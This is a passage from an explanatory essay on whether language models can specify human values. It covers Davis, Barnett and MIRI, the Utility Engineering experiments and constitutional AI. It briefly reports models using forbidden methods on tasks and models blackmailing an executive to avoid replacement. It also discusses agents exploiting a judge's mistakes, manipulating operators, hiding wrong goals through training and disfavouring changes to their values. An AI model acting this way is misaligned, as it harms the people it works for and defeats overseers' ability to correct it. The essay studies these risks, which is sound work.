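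This seems to answer several of the questions that make a dataset hard to design. An outcome can be described in a paragraph of ordinary prose. The model fills in what a human reader would take for granted, and it can rate events that have never happened, because people have written novels, laws and philosophy about them. It can also predict that people care more about whether a happy-looking figure has a brain than about the wind, so its questions would be better than those of Soares's imaginary system. Perhaps designers could describe each possible outcome to a language model and use its answer as the rating, without compiling a dataset of outcomes.

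### Davis and the admirable dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made an early version of this case in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that moral terms are very hard to define for a machine because the definition must end in its programming language, and ultimately in operations on memory registers. Davis replied that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumed someone would solve. He considered understanding ethics as people do today "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine needs that understanding to follow a story, and also to manipulate people, as Bostrom feared it would. Davis found it hard to see why it would be technically difficult to make a machine follow human morality if it already understood it.

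Davis proposed a minimum standard: the designers name some admirable people who are dead, and tell the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine learns about them from their biographies and can't change their minds. Davis thought this rule would be enough to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, but he did not mean it to guide everyday decisions.

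MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. It adds that programmers who write Davis's rule before they have a capable AI must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they wait until the AI can define these terms for them, they need some reason to trust its definitions.

Language models have weakened the second argument. They can use the words "Gandhi" and "disapprove" competently without being superintelligent, so designers can work with that understanding while they can still correct the system.

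### Barnett's argument and the replies

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished understanding values from specifying them. A system that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent. To specify values, designers need a function they can consult that takes an outcome and returns its value. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one for outcomes described in words, at about the level of an average person. He expected later models that also handle images to be adequate. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

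Part of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. When he restated his argument a year later, he gave more weight to the point that language models usually do what users mean rather than taking their instructions to a literal extreme.

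Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard task is getting values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it creates more ways for that task to go wrong. Barnett quotes a similar remark by Soares, that "the hard bit is in making it care". Soares makes the same point with an analogy to natural selection and contraceptives.

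The 2015 report supports this reply. Soares writes in its introduction that a system must understand people's intentions and must also "be purposefully constructed to pursue them". Later he grants that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the data to work out that brains matter more than breezes, but says it would be hard to design the system to use this information in exactly the right way. The report doesn't predict that advanced machines would fail to understand people, and Barnett says he doesn't read it that way.

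But the report also treats specification as a problem in its own right. It calls safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "no easy task", and lists ambiguity identification as an open problem. Barnett is right that language models are progress on both. In 2015, a program that rated written outcomes about as well as an average person would have been a useful part of a value learner. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability to arrive so early.

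How useful that part is depends on the rest of the system. One participant in the debate objected that a program could also telephone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody would call that a breakthrough in alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a language model answers faster than a person on the telephone and can read the agent's plan. The more serious difficulty is that an agent searching for the outcome a model rates highest will tend to find the model's mistakes. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and he is probably right about a model that only gives advice. But a model whose ratings a powerful agent tries to maximise needs to be reliable on much stranger cases than an adviser usually sees.

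Defenders of MIRI's position also argue that preferences might be harder to teach than facts. A false belief about chemistry causes failures at many tasks, so training on any of them tends to correct it. An agent with a wrong goal may not fail at any task, because behaving well for now can serve that goal. Their opponents answer that developers control the training and can penalise bad behaviour as directly as bad chemistry. This is true of behaviour that developers can elicit and recognise, but it doesn't help when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

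The contraception analogy leaves this question open because natural selection could not describe a goal to our ancestors and then train them on their answers. Developers do roughly that with language models.

### Do language models have a consistent ranking?

Mantas Mazeika, who led the earlier work on ranked videos, later studied language models' own preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The team showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments, the team asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

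They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, an outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a spread σ, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. If both spreads are 1, it should do so about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the team left out of the fit, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

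The team tested 23 models, and the more capable ones had more consistent preferences. One measure was how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a circle, as Maurice's did. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of cases, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility.

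In another test, each model rated situations that could lead to a good or a bad result, with different probabilities. Larger models' ratings were closer to those of someone who valued only the results. This pattern disappeared when the team changed the probabilities so that, for example, working hard made a promotion less likely. The test provides a little evidence for De Font-Reaulx's idea that values explain one another, though the evidence comes from language models, not people.

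A consistent ranking can still be a bad one. To compare quantities of different things, the team fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of units, such as lives, and a and b differ for each kind. From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks it directly.

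These ratios are easy to over-interpret. If two kinds of life have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the two b's gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.35 in that difference doubles or halves the rate. The curve is also an odd measure of the value of lives. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10, so the curve does not count lives equally even within one country.

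### What the forced choice leaves out

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to rate two lives as equally valuable. When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging cancels out a tendency to choose one letter whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't show whether a model rates two outcomes as equally good or can't compare them.

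To check whether rewording mattered, the team also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with "Red" and "Blue", and inserted questions into long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. But these variations all kept the two-option format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested models on questions about cultural values and found that the answers vary a great deal with the format. They warn that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture.

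The two findings are compatible, since a ranking can stay the same when a question is reworded and still depend on the kind of question. That dependence would be a serious weakness in a value learner, because whoever chose the question would also be choosing some of the values. The models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier, so the particular exchange rates are weak evidence about current models.

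### Sentences and events

Even if a model's ranking of sentences is perfectly stable, it might not be a ranking of the events they describe. The team's question describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model prefers. This resembles Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of a proposition depends on what else is likely to be true if that proposition is true. News that a patient in a poor country has survived a deadly illness might suggest that hospitals there are improving, while the same news from a rich country suggests very little. A model could therefore prefer the first sentence and still value both patients equally. Its choice would reflect both what it predicts and what it values, much like an annotator's preference between two answers about a blood thinner.

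It is also unclear whose values the ranking reflects. A language model can't use a kayak, so its answer presumably draws on what kayaks mean to people, or on the character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues found that one model's rankings could differ greatly depending on which politician they told it to be. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between its rankings as Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. The same network can evidently represent many people's values, and it is a separate question which of them guide its actions.

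Mazeika's team tried to answer it with open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that a model's open answers tend to agree with the answers used to fit its utilities, but the fire was hypothetical and the model only wrote text.

Tests in which models can act are less reassuring. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using methods that its tasks forbade. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. Some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, including some that wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical, so a model can recognise an action as wrong and still take it. Anthropic deliberately built the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results do not show how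 often models would do this in ordinary use.

One result from *Utility Engineering* bears on Soares's worry about correction. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their stronger preferences. They say this does not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. But if models come to act on such rankings, those with the most consistent values may also be the hardest to correct.

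### "Do what I mean"

If an AI already has a good model of people, designers could try to connect that model to its goals. Soares describes one such design, "do what I mean", in which the designers mark part of the agent's world model as the model of the operator and write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. Another mechanism then adjusts the agent's ratings of outcomes to match those preferences. At the clinic, the agent would work out what the head nurse would prefer and rate the treatments accordingly, so it would not need a label for every combination of cure and consent.

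This needs more components than learning from labels, and the added components can fail. The marked part must still represent the nurse when the agent switches from modelling her as a simple list of preferences to modelling her as a body made of cells. The agent might also find that it can raise its ratings by making the nurse easier to please. Designers can't forbid all influence on her, because every question the agent asks will influence her a little.

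Soares adds that operators may want something they can't state, such as what they would choose if they knew more and had longer to think. An agent could search for moral arguments that would change their minds. A powerful search might find an argument that is extremely persuasive and wrong, even though arguments that persuade intelligent sceptics in everyday life are often sound. Asking the operators to label that argument valid or invalid would not help, since it would already have persuaded them.

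Developers of chat models now do something similar with written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives two responses and a principle, and picks the response that follows the principle better. Its choices become training labels. OpenAI described a related method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), in which a judge model scores responses against the company's written safety rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for many of the principles and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

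| | Soares's design | Written principles with a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | the operator's, as the agent models them | those of the document's authors, as the judge interprets them |
| How designers extract them | explicit rules | instructions in ordinary language |
| What gets a rating | possible outcomes | mostly responses |
| How a system could cheat | change the operator | write something that misleads the judge |

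The modern version is much easier to build because its principles can be written in ordinary language. A principle such as "treat patients only with their informed agreement" covers cases its authors never imagined, and a competent judge can recognise that a signature on page nine may not amount to agreement. Developers can also reuse the same principle with a better judge later. But neither the principle nor the judge can supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as whether the patient understood the form.

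An experiment in *Utility Engineering* is closer to Soares's design because it uses a model of people to rate outcomes. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play six American citizens, with profiles based on census data, and vote on which of two outcomes each citizen preferred. They then trained a smaller model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority vote on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and the team also found less political bias in its rankings.

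This produced 12,746 labelled comparisons of outcomes without asking any citizens, so the labels are only as good as the model's estimate of what citizens want. The test was also fairly easy. The questions drew on 373 outcomes, and the team split the questions, rather than the outcomes, into training and test sets. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the smaller model had probably seen nearly every test outcome in other pairs. Testing it on outcomes absent from training would better show how it would rate new ones.

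### Are preferences the right target?

All these designs assume that an AI should learn what people prefer. Kaj Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), doubts that preferences, in the economist's sense, amount to values. Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a choice. In one of Sotala's examples, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. A learner that looked only at their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

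A black box also can't show how a value should apply to something new. American law once held that a landowner controlled the space above the land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed sensible because it hardly weakened landowners' position and made air travel possible. To reach that judgement, a learner would need to know why people had wanted the old rule.

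*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further. It argues that preferences fail to capture the rich content of human values, and that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A clinic's agent would then follow standards for medical assistants rather than try to work out which possible world its patients like best. This fits current practice fairly well, since a chat model's constitution is more like a code of conduct than a utility function.

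*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that the motivations that matter most for safety are those that make an AI refuse to go rogue, and that these apply to actions, not to long-term outcomes. An AI that reliably refuses to deceive or coerce anyone could have a rather inaccurate idea of the best possible future without doing much harm.

A defender of preferences can reply that a rule against coercion is itself a preference, namely for histories in which the agent coerces nobody. This works, as it does for Maurice's two evenings at home, if outcomes include enough detail about how they came about, but it doesn't settle which details to include. A stronger reply is that an agent with standards for its actions still has to compare outcomes. A medical assistant has to choose among many permitted treatments, so it needs to know how much a patient would give up for two more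 years of life. Even the rule against treating people without consent requires the agent to recognise consent when the only evidence is a signed form.
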